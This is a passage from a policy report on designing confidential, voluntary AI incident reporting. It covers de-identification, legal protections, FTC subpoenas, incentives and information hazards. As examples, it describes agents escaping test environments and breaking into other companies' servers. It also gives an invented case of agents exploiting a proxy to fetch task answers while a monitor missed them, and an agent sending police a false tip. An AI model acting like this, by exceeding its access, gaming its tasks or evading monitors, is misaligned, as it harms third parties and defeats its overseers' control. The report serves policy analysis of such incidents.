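- which circumstances, such as a crime or imminent danger, end the protection

Wei and Heim's categories of open, confidential and anonymous systems describe only who can learn the reporter's identity. This matters most to an employee, who mainly wants to hide her identity from her employer. Leaving her name out of the published report may not be enough. If the report describes a test log that only six people had seen, her manager could make a good guess at who reported it.

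A company cares more about what regulators and courts can do with the report. Warner's 2026 bill deals with public-records requests but not with regulators. A custodian outside government might avoid public-records laws, though a court could still order it to hand over its files.

ASRS is protected against such orders because NASA has no names left to hand over. A custodian of AI incident reports might not be able to discard names in the same way, since it could need to question the reporter about a lasting flaw years later.

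Some exceptions are necessary. If a company reports that its agent is copying itself across hospital computers, the custodian has to warn the hospitals. It could do that without saying whose agent it is, so an exception for imminent danger could release the technical facts and keep the company's name secret unless responders needed it. ASRS's exceptions for crimes and accidents are much broader, because they release the names too.

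Reporters also need to know in advance when an exception applies. It is hard to say whether a model that could help someone make a pathogen is an "imminent" danger if nobody has tried to use it that way. The custodian could publish examples and let people describe an event hypothetically before they file a report.

### Few developers, easy guesses

De-identification suits aviation because many crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports. Without names, a report of a confusing approach could have come from any of those crews. Removing names would protect frontier AI developers less, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If each detail in a report rules out half of the organisations that might have written it, three details would cut 1,000 hospitals to 125 and five frontier developers to about one.

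Readers can also work out who was involved by combining a de-identified report with what they already know. A report on the summer's best-known breach might say that a developer's agents left a security evaluation and broke into a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who had followed the news would think of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Rival developers may recognise more, since some of their staff used to work at each other's companies, and the owner of an affected website can check the report against its traffic logs.

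### Removing the details from an invented report

Here is an invented report from a frontier developer:

> On 3 March, Company A was training Model 7 on software tasks, with 40,000 agents running at once. The agents could download code libraries only from an internal server, but that server forwarded any request it could not fill to the open internet. Eleven agents discovered this and used it to fetch the answers to their tasks from a public website. The company's monitor missed this for nine hours because it covered only the agents' commands, not the server's traffic.

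The table shows what happens as the custodian removes more and more.

| Details removed | Who might still recognise the developer | What other companies lose |
|---|---|---|
| Company, model and exact date | Anyone who knows who was training on that scale | Almost nothing |
| The number of agents | Rivals who know who was training on software tasks | How rare the behaviour was |
| The training run and the type of task | Former staff who know the server; the website's owner | Whether training might have encouraged the behaviour |
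| The server, the website and the monitor's blind spot | Probably only people inside the company | The cause and the fix |

The remaining text would read something like "Some AI agents got around limits on their internet access, and monitoring missed it for several hours." That sentence fits several events of 2026 and contains no details that a security engineer could check.

Even the figures alone could help other companies. Eleven agents in 40,000 is fewer than three in 10,000. If another company tested 100 of its own agents and the problem occurred at the same rate, it would have about a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Without the figures, it might reasonably conclude that it didn't have the problem.

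It also matters that the agents did this during training. If fetching the answers raised their scores, training would have strengthened the habit, so other developers should check their training runs as well as their finished products. A developer who read only that "some agents" had done this would not know to check the training runs.

The custodian could save the most useful part by publishing advice without describing the incident. It might tell companies to check whether the servers that supply code libraries pass requests to the internet, and to monitor those servers' traffic. Engineers would get the fix without learning that anything had happened. But researchers would learn nothing about how agents behave, and a busy engineer may ignore a warning without a real case. The custodian could also wait until a second company reported the same gap and describe the two cases together, though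 everyone else would remain exposed in the meantime.

A fuller version could be sent only to other frontier developers, who could learn the most from it. But they are also the readers most likely to recognise the company, and they compete with it.

### What the 2015 sharing law covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest of any existing American law to offering these promises. It protects companies that share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures with the government or with one another. A cyber threat indicator describes a threat to a computer system, such as a method of getting past its security controls. A defensive measure detects or blocks such a threat.

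According to the law's text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, agencies must withhold this information from requests under federal, state or local public-records laws. Sharing it with the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or any other legal privilege. Companies can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. Federal and state regulators may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules. The law also shields companies from liability for sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

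These protections are narrower than they sound. The liability shield covers the act of sharing, so a customer could not sue a company for telling the government about an attack but could still sue it over the attack. The limit on regulators applies to "lawful" activities, and an agent's break-in at another company may not be lawful. The government may also use the information to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the main federal law against hacking. It is unclear whether a company commits a crime when its agent hacks someone without instructions, so a cautious lawyer would worry that sharing could expose a client to prosecution.

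The law is also designed to spread information widely. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to run a system that automatically passes what it receives to all the "appropriate" federal agencies in real time. This suits the digital fingerprint of a virus, which is useful to every agency and does not embarrass anyone, much better than it suits a company's candid account of its own mistake. However, CISA also offers a way to share AI incidents without attribution.

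Most AI safety failures fall outside the law because they do not threaten a computer system. When Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, for example, it typed into a public form. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions does not threaten a computer system either, nor does an algorithm that unfairly rejects loan applications. The method that OpenAI's agents used to enter Hugging Face would probably qualify as an indicator, but the law would be less likely to cover an explanation of why the agents attacked, which a safety researcher would also want.

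Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes a November report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Experts told the office that uncertainty over liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. The office added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the cyber information-sharing law predates generative AI.

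Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call that the current definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. He would like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Adding such terms would help with security, but it would not protect reports of discrimination or of a model that deceives its operators.

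The table compares the law with ASRS and Moran's bill, which offers the strongest legal protection of the AI bills in Congress.

| Promise | ASRS | 2015 sharing law | Moran's 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's identity | Known to NASA until it removes the name | Limits on personal data, but no promise to hide the company | Known to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Who sees the content | The public, after de-identification | Many federal agencies, and any companies the sender chooses | The Secretary and ten congressional leaders and chairs |
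| Use by regulators | Not in enforcement, with some exceptions | Not against lawful activities | Not against the developer, with some exceptions |
| Courts and public records | No names left to obtain | Exempt from public-records laws | No use as evidence against the developer |
| When protection ends | Crimes and accidents | Specific threats of serious harm; listed crimes | Response to a danger; enforcement of the reporting duty |

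### A promise that keeps expiring

Congress has twice let the 2015 sharing law expire. Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, reports that the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Short extensions have kept the law in force since then. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension, in a funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

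A lapse leaves new sharing unprotected, though it does not make sharing illegal. A company that discovered an attack on 1 February could have warned the government that day without legal protection or waited two days for protection to return.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law for ten years. Starks (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that the Senate's version has no such extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, will not support a long renewal unless it also stops federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a simple extension. The two sides were still deadlocked on 23 November. Their dispute is not about AI, but any AI reporting scheme that relied on this law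 would depend on the outcome.

The lapses may have done little damage so far. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. In a joint letter, 35 business groups argued that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, but they were lobbying for the renewal. Companies that have shared information about cyber threats for a decade have routines and contacts that can survive a gap of a few weeks. Almost all participants in an AI reporting system would be newcomers, so a lapse would probably hurt it more.

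Congress could avoid this problem by keeping the protection for reports already filed when a reporting programme expires. It could also restore protection retroactively after a lapse, as one of Senator Gary Peters's bills would have done for the gap in 2025. But a company deciding whether to report during a lapse could hardly rely on that, because it would not know whether Congress would pass such a bill.

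### What the subpoenas could reach

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Its investigation had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

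Strong legal confidentiality would protect what a company tells a custodian, but anyone with the power to demand the underlying facts could still get them from the company. Suppose Anthropic had sent a confidential report of every incident to a custodian with this protection. The FTC could not have obtained those reports from the custodian, but it could still have demanded Anthropic's own logs, emails and test transcripts, and questioned executives about what happened.

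The 2015 sharing law works similarly. Agencies may not use shared indicators for consumer protection, so the FTC could not have built a deception case on them. But the law's sharing system does not limit "legally compelled participation in a Federal investigation", which presumably includes answering a subpoena.

Protecting only the report would still matter, because the report is where a company would explain what it did wrong. A log might record that an agent sent a false tip in July and that nobody looked at it until September. In a candid report, the company might add that staff had asked for better monitoring and managers had put it off. Without protection, the company's lawyers would probably remove that admission, and the custodian would lose the most useful part of the report.

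That sentence would also interest the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. If a company advertised strong safeguards while privately reporting that they kept failing, the discrepancy might be evidence of deception. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may be looking for this kind of discrepancy.

A law could reasonably protect the report and any drafts that the company wrote only for the custodian. If it also protected the logs, a company could withhold evidence by attaching it to a report.

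The recent White House process does not appear to offer even the narrower protection. Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which demands immediate disclosure, and also chairs the FTC, which is investigating the industry. A company might still comply with the demand, but it would have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

A promise of confidentiality would have to bind the states too. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A federal promise would not have reassured OpenAI if state officials could still use the reports. The 2015 sharing law and Moran's bill both limit what states can do with the information.

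### What the nonprofits used

On 12 November, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to halt further development of the companies' most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices.

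Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for the nonprofits, says in its introduction that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. It also mentions the false tip in Philadelphia. The footnotes for all four incidents cite news reports.

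A confidential channel would have kept an event out of the complaint only if nobody had made it public. Hugging Face, for example, could have disclosed the summer's breach regardless of what OpenAI told a custodian. The Philadelphia tip is different because the police did not know an AI had written it. If Anthropic had reported it only to a custodian, the nonprofits would probably never have heard of it, and the police would not have learned that an AI wrote the tip.

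Much of the complaint's introduction relies on Anthropic's own statements about AI risk rather than on incidents. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a filing for Anthropic's planned sale of shares, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. No reporting system would have kept these statements secret, because Anthropic's executives chose to speak publicly about the risks and a company selling shares has to describe them to investors.

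Confidentiality would matter more if the case went ahead and the nonprofits asked for internal documents. They could then try to obtain every report the companies had sent to a custodian, which would list the companies' failures in their own words. A rule like Moran's, which keeps reports out of evidence, would make the case harder for the nonprofits but not impossible.

### Victims and the public

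Critics of confidential reporting worry that it hides harm from the people who suffered it. A patient may want to watch for fraud or complain after an agent opens her medical records, but she can't do either if only the developer and the custodian of the records know about it. Customers and voters also have an interest in knowing which companies keep losing control of their agents.

Supporters can reply that the custodian could publish aggregate findings. It might announce that it had received 60 reports of agents leaving their test environments, and that in more than half of these cases monitors had failed to detect the escape for over an hour. The public would learn that the problem was common and that monitoring was poor, which is more than it could learn if companies reported nothing. As with ASRS, though, the figures would not show how often such escapes happen.

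Aggregates are also hard to publish safely when there are so few developers. If two companies account for all the reports in a category, each can subtract its own and learn the other's total. The custodian could avoid this by combining categories or waiting for more companies to report, but that would make the findings less specific or delay them. Hospitals also couldn't use aggregates to find out which supplier to avoid.

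This reply addresses the public's general interest in AI safety, but not the patient's need to be told what happened to her records. A reporting law could therefore keep the report confidential but require the company to notify anyone its system had harmed or put at risk. The company would not have to send those people its analysis of the cause.

Whether the public would lose out overall depends on what companies would have done without the confidential channel. Most near misses inside a company would never have become public, so the public loses nothing when they are reported confidentially. But Anthropic voluntarily published its October account of unintended actions. If a confidential channel had existed, Anthropic might have used it instead, and the public would have known less. The channel could reduce this risk by offering confidentiality only for events that stayed inside the company,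 or only after the company had told any outsiders affected. Under the second rule, Anthropic could have reported the Philadelphia tip in confidence only after calling the police.

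## Why a developer or deployer would report voluntarily

Confidentiality reduces the harm a company risks by reporting, but it doesn't give the company anything in return. A company that finds a failure in its own logs can fix it and say nothing. It will report the failure to a voluntary system only if doing so leaves it better off than staying silent, or at least not much worse off.

### One company's decision

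A company that reports an incident may gain other companies' data, help from the custodian's experts and goodwill from officials. It may also lose a lawsuit, reveal trade secrets, damage its reputation and use a good deal of staff time. In deciding whether to report, it should count only the gains and losses that result from reporting. For example, findings that the custodian publishes for everyone give the company no reason to report, because it would get them anyway.

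Suppose a developer's agent leaves a test environment and reads files on another company's server, and nobody outside the developer notices.

| Term | No incentives | With incentives | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' data and help | $0, since everyone gets it | +$150,000 | Reserving full access for contributors |
| Goodwill | +$50,000 | +$100,000 | Formal credit with regulators |
| Extra legal risk | 2% of $20 million = −$400,000 | 0.5% of $20 million = −$100,000 | Limited immunity |
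| Lost secrets | 5% of $2 million = −$100,000 | 2.5% of $2 million = −$50,000 | Confidentiality |
| Reputation | 4% of $5 million = −$200,000 | 2% of $5 million = −$100,000 | Confidentiality |
| Staff time | 200 hours at $250 = −$50,000 | 40 hours at $250 = −$10,000 | A short form |
| Total | −$700,000 | −$10,000 | |

Without incentives, reporting would cost the developer $700,000. Immunity would help most, but on its own it would still leave the developer $400,000 worse off. All the incentives together would cut the loss to $10,000, which a conscientious manager might accept.

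A penalty for concealment, by contrast, makes silence more expensive. If the developer faced a $2 million fine, as in Moran's bill, and saw a 10% chance of getting caught, silence would carry an expected cost of $200,000. With the other incentives in place, reporting would then be $190,000 cheaper than silence. Without them, the fine would make reporting cheaper only if the chance of getting caught were above 35%.

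Real companies would have to guess most of these numbers, and different guesses could change the result. If the worst lawsuit cost $5 million instead of $20 million, the incentives would leave the developer $65,000 ahead without any fine.

A developer also gains little by staying silent if the victim can go public anyway, as in the Hugging Face breach. A voluntary system may therefore mostly receive reports of incidents that outsiders can already see, rather than those that only the developer could report.

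### The proposed incentives

Several proposals would give limited immunity to those who report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is mainly about outside inspections of AI companies, describes a safe harbour for a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The company could get a reduced penalty or none, except in certain serious cases or where it had acted in bad faith. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, suggests liability protection for anyone who reports in good faith.

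But immunity from a regulator would do little for American AI developers, because they have no equivalent of the FAA and probably worry more about private lawsuits and state attorneys general. An offer that didn't address those would barely reduce the largest cost in the table.

Fear of liability also affects whether a company has anything useful to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes companies and insurers that prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury investigation findings in case they look like evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Wei and Heim say that firms expecting litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

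Croxton and colleagues proposed a hub that would reward reporting mainly with fuller or earlier access to other companies' reports. A company that refused to let other contributors see its report would lose that access unless it agreed to share a redacted version without its name. This exchange is fair in principle, but a company could file one trivial report, redact most of it and still get access. A hospital with no incidents of its own would have nothing to trade for access, even though it might badly need a warning.

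The short forms that Croxton et al. and Robusto want would save only $40,000 in the example, but paperwork adds up when several agencies want reports. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents across 22 agencies, some of which duplicate each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the government should make reporting a company's easiest option and send back bulletins on trends and good practice in return.

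Croxton and colleagues also expect companies that report to win favour with enforcement agencies. The Indian proposal includes a similar incentive, "compliance benefits" for companies that manage risks proactively. Informal favour is a weak incentive because a grateful official may have left by the time a case comes up. A company's lawyers could more easily estimate the value of a published rule that cut penalties by a fixed share.

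Governments and insurers could also make reporting a condition of doing business with them. In 2024, White House memoranda required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, according to Wei and Heim. This is voluntary in the sense that a contractor can avoid the duty by not bidding, though it may not feel voluntary to a company that depends on federal work. An insurer could charge less to clients who report near misses, but it would have to promise not to raise premiums for those who report many, or clients would stop reporting them.

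Wei and Heim say penalties for failing to report may be effective in mandatory systems. A voluntary system cannot fine companies for not reporting, but it could still punish active concealment, such as lying to the custodian or destroying logs after an incident. Wei and Heim also describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. A law could forbid settlements that stop a victim from telling the custodian.

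### Deployers and employees

A deployer, such as a hospital that buys an AI triage system, may see the harm before the developer does, but it usually can't inspect the model or find out whether other customers have had the same problem. If five other hospitals had reported the problem, a custodian could tell the hospital that the fault was probably in the product and not in its own set-up, which would be very useful. The hospital also has few AI secrets that a report could reveal.

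A hospital that deploys a model may face as much legal risk as the developer, since an injured patient would probably sue the hospital. It could also complain only to its supplier, which is easier than filing a report. The supplier might fix the fault, but hospitals using another product built on the same model wouldn't hear about it. Wei and Heim think the market may come to include more intermediaries that combine models from several developers. A hospital might then not know whose model had failed.

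Proposals disagree about who needs incentives and who needs a legal duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests mandatory reporting for model developers and voluntary reporting for the people and companies that use their models. The Indian proposal would require telecoms operators, who run the AI systems, to report high-risk incidents, while offering incentives to equipment makers, vendors and consumers. California was considering general-purpose models, whose developers hold most of the relevant information. India already regulates telecoms operators, so it can impose a new duty on them more easily than on a software supplier.

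An employee's decision is very different from the one in the table. An engineer who reports her employer's failure gets almost none of the benefit from pooled data and could lose her job. A safe harbour for the company does not help her unless the law also protects her from retaliation, as Croxton and colleagues and Robusto both propose. Croxton and colleagues had particular reason for concern because reports in 2024 alleged that OpenAI had used nondisparagement agreements to stop staff from speaking out.

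Wei and Heim cite research which found that fear of reprisal also affects a company's internal reporting system when the government requires the company to pass on reports with names attached. Requiring AI developers to report incidents could therefore lead employees to report less to their own safety teams, unless companies could leave out employees' names.

### Evidence from doctors

Much of the evidence about what encourages reporting comes from medicine. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. That supports legal protection, but the survey measured only what doctors said they would do, not how many more reports they would file. Doctors are also individuals whose patients might sue them, so the figure is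 better evidence about an AI company's staff than about its board.

Garbutt, Waterman and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,082 American physicians for *Lost opportunities* and found most of them willing to share what they knew about errors and near misses. According to a summary of the survey, *Physicians want to learn from medical mistakes*, the most common request was for reports to be confidential and protected from legal discovery (88%). Physicians also wanted evidence that reports would lead to improvements (85%) and a process that took less than two minutes (66%). A custodian that kept reports confidential but never visibly fixed anything would probably disappoint these physicians.

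*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions, but only 30 of those were about litigation. The reporting process itself was mentioned as a barrier 110 times. The number of mentions is a crude measure of a barrier's importance, but it suggests that short forms matter more to individuals than they did to the company in the table.

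Removing the threat of lawsuits may not be enough to get people to report. The Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group, quotes a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* which noted that only a quarter of doctors told patients about errors. The figure was similar in New Zealand, where a no-fault system had largely replaced malpractice suits decades earlier. This is only a partial objection to legal protection, because telling a patient face to face is much harder than filing a confidential report.

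### The railways that stayed out

Railways provide better evidence about companies, because each railway decides whether to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System that NASA runs for the Federal Railroad Administration. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a study by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that 23 of nearly 800 American railways (under 3%) belonged in August 2022. These railways employed about 27,000 of the 117,000 eligible workers (23%), but none of the largest freight railways had joined.

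The system offered several of the incentives that people now propose for AI. The regulator paid NASA to process the reports. If a worker's report met the conditions, the regulator took no enforcement action against the worker or the railway over the event. Seven of the eight members that GAO interviewed said they had learned of safety problems through the system that they would otherwise have missed.

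GAO also asked 14 railways why they did not take part. It did not choose them to be representative, but their answers are worth taking seriously:

- Ten, including all seven of the largest freight railways, had their own internal reporting systems.
- Six had concerns about the protection from discipline, and half of those feared that workers would report incidents to escape punishment.
- Five thought the system too slow, since NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a report in order to protect the worker.
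- Five doubted that it was really confidential. One small railway said it had too few staff and incidents to hide anyone's identity.

AI developers could raise all of these objections. They have their own monitoring teams, they may want to dismiss an engineer who switched off a safeguard, and a 30-day delay is long when a new model may come out in the meantime. Frontier developers share the small railway's problem because there are so few of them.

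After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, public pressure led all the largest freight railways to promise to join the confidential reporting program, but their participation remained limited. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024) announced that one of them, Norfolk Southern, would start with a pilot for about 1,000 workers, out of more than 100,000 at the large freight companies. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reports that two and a half years after the accident none had fully joined, although BNSF had also started a partial trial. A federal working group on the railways' objections had ended in an impasse. By then 30 smaller freight and passenger railways were taking part, according to the rail union BLET.

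The large railways may have declined to join a system that reduces accidents. According to an analysis by the regulator, cited by CBS News, accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railways that joined, compared with 3% at the others over the same period. Railways that volunteer for a safety programme may be improving anyway, and many of the members carry passengers, so the system probably explains only part of the difference.

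Even when a company joins, its staff may hold back. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot of confidential reporting at three terminals of one large railway. Workers doubted the promises about confidentiality and discipline, and their reports often lacked the detail that reviewers needed. The pilot was due to last a year, and the railway had dropped other safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to expect it to drop this one too. The regulator's original trial of the system ran for five years. An AI company that tried confidential reporting for six months and got few reports would have learned very little about whether it could work.

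### Free riding

A company is free riding if it learns from other companies' reports and files none itself. Suppose there are 20 companies, and each report costs the company that files it $50,000 but is worth $10,000 to every company, including the one that filed it. If all 20 file one report, each gains $150,000. A company that files nothing while the other 19 report gains $190,000. Every company therefore has an incentive not to report, but if none of them report, none gain anything.

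Developers and deployers might report voluntarily because a shared system gives them information that no company could easily get alone. *To Err Is Human* (National Academies, 2000), a study of medical errors, points out that voluntary systems are particularly useful for finding errors too rare for one organisation to detect. If a failure happens at each of 20 companies once every ten years, one company may take it for a freak event, while a custodian collecting reports from all 20 would see about two cases a year.

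The reward that Croxton and colleagues propose directly counters free riding, because a company that withholds its reports loses the best access. GAO, by contrast, found that NASA and the railway regulator shared too little with railways outside the system, and advised the regulator to send safety trends and success stories to the whole industry. This could help prevent accidents on railways outside the system, and those that see the benefits may decide to join. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests letting agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers that could benefit.

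A custodian could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the searchable database, detailed analysis and expert help for contributors. But a small deployer with nothing to contribute would then get the warning without the detail that explains it.

Free riding may also be a smaller problem than the arithmetic suggests. NASA opened its database of railway reports to the public in 2021, so any railway could read more than 17,500 of them without joining the reporting system. Yet free access was not among the main reasons GAO's 14 railways gave for staying out. They mostly thought they would learn little or risk too much by joining. Seven of 31 non-members surveyed had barely heard of the system. It would be sensible to tell AI companies what a reporting system offers and show them that it works before designing elaborate rules to keep free riders out.

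### Does competition defeat voluntary reporting?

Wei and Heim doubt that a system like ASRS would suit AI, partly because of competition. Other companies may need details of a developer's model and training data to learn from an incident, and developers have been reluctant to share them. Airlines compete too, but a report about a confusing runway light reveals nothing about an airline's prices or routes, whereas a report on why an agent cheated during training might reveal how the company trains its agents.

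*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, says that concern about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. It contrasts this with the European Union's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require reports to be de-identified, and follow a "just culture", meaning that people aren't punished for honest mistakes. The aviation example suggests that companies in a competitive industry can still report incidents. But because a legal duty supports that system, it is better evidence for a mixed system than for a purely voluntary one.

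Another reply is that the incentive to report depends on the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that reporting systems may work better for "common interest risks", which everyone who might report wants to reduce. If criminals found a way to hijack agents through a software tool that every developer used, each developer would want the others to fix it, because one compromised company could endanger the rest. But a developer whose model lied to customers would rather fix the problem quietly than give rivals something to use against it in sales pitches. The California report suggests that safe harbours or other incentives could help where there is no shared interest.

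Developers have also disclosed embarrassing incidents by choice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. A reputation for candour may help a company that sells AI to governments and banks. So competition does not rule out voluntary reporting, but it probably affects which incidents companies report. A custodian that relied on goodwill would probably receive many reports about outside attackers and faulty shared tools, and far fewer about behaviour that a company's own training had caused.

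## Handling hazardous technical details in reports

Incident reports can contain information hazards, which are true information that could enable harm if it spread. The details that would let another developer check for a failure are often the same ones that would let a criminal cause it. A company could safely tell its rivals that one of its agents had sent the police a false tip, but telling them exactly how a tester had persuaded a chatbot to help with a biological weapon would be much riskier.

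Storing the reports adds to the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US government office to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities, predicts that adversaries will try to steal those reports. Most AI incident reports would be useless to a thief, but a few might contain working methods for misusing a model.

Refusing to accept those few reports would not make anyone safer. The same proposal warns that people without a trusted channel may publish too early and alert the wrong readers. People already post many jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) on social media, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws.

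### Why a fix may not come first

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a fault usually tells the maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and the details become public once users have had time to install it. By then the details mostly help defenders.

Unsafe behaviour in a model is hard to patch. The developer can add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but the weakness remains and someone may find a way around the filter. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the filter, and the developer can't recall those copies. Some reports describe a dangerous capability rather than a fault, such as a model being so good at biology that it may be able to help someone make a weapon.

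Other companies' models may share the weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures may carry over from one model to another, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Many AI products run on another company's model, so the company that receives a report may not control the part that failed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 48% of model providers had a programme for disclosing AI vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of other AI vendors.

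If five developers share a weakness and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing it within three months, the chance that all five will have fixed it by then is about 33%. A custodian that published the details after three months would probably expose at least one developer that was still vulnerable, but waiting for all five might take years.

Some AI failures can be fixed quickly. If agents reach the internet through a badly configured server, the company can fix the server in an afternoon and let the custodian publish soon afterwards. It makes sense to base the publication delay on how long the weakness is likely to last, whether or not AI caused it.

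### Separating the lesson from the method

A report of a dangerous capability might describe what the model did, how the tester got it to do so, and what it produced. Most of the hazard is in the method and the output, so the custodian can ask for a short summary and keep the prompts and transcripts in a technical annex that fewer people can read.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends that the receiving office collect only the information it needs to pass a report to the right agency. Technical details that the office never receives can't be stolen from it, but staff who see only summaries may not notice that two companies have described the same technique in different words.

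The company could keep the annex, but it might then change it before an investigator asked to see it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, describes a safeguard. Its public files leave out the most dangerous details, while a restricted archive holds the full transcripts. Reviewers can receive a cryptographic commitment, such as a short code calculated from the archive, which no longer matches if anyone later alters the archive. A matching code shows that the files are unchanged, but not that they were complete or accurate to begin with.

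FLARE-AI keeps no central archive of reports that an attacker could steal. The reporter fills in a form, downloads the report and can choose which developers, agencies and databases receive it. But no single organisation is sure to see every report, so a pattern might go unnoticed.

Secure submission also matters, because emailing an annex can leave copies of it in several places. An encrypted upload form is safer, but each extra step will put some people off reporting.

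Some evidence should never go to the custodian. Merely possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime, even if an AI model generated them. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* raises a similar problem with nuclear secrets. If a model works out classified information, the person who prompted it might break the law by receiving or mishandling the answer. A custodian should explain these legal risks before anyone uploads files.

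### Deciding who can read the details

Under tiered access, different groups receive different amounts of detail. Croxton and colleagues propose guaranteeing that only government agencies could see sensitive details of how an AI system works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also favours tiered disclosure. It covers models of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which raise the same problem because a detailed scenario could serve as a plan.

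Need-to-know release limits access further, to people whose work requires the information. If each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking an annex, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 200 readers and 2% with 20. But the 180 people left out might include an engineer who would have recognised the problem in her own company's model.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests letting organisations subscribe to reports by tag. For example, Meta could follow reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency could follow reports about cybersecurity. This would spare people from reading reports that don't concern them. Tags would work less well for weaknesses that several models share, because a developer might not receive a report about a rival's model that also applied to its own.

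Some material should probably go straight to government staff with security clearances. A custodian with a background in software would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on pathogens was dangerous, and emailing outside experts to ask would be reckless. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes sending reports to specialist agencies, such as CISA for cyberattacks. It notes that the Department of Energy has classified facilities for testing AI and is linked to the agency responsible for nuclear security.

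Requiring security clearance has drawbacks, because the people who understand the weapon may not understand the AI model. If a cleared biologist finds a model's answer alarming but cannot tell an uncleared engineer why, the engineer may build a filter that blocks the wrong things. University researchers would also be unable to test whether the fix works.

Wei and Heim describe systems in which local or national bodies filter reports and pass up only what applies widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency's incident system, for instance, generally requires a country to have its own national system before it joins. An international AI body could likewise receive each country's lessons without the hazardous technical details. However, a national body might discard a detail that would have matched a report from abroad.

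### The Traffic Light Protocol

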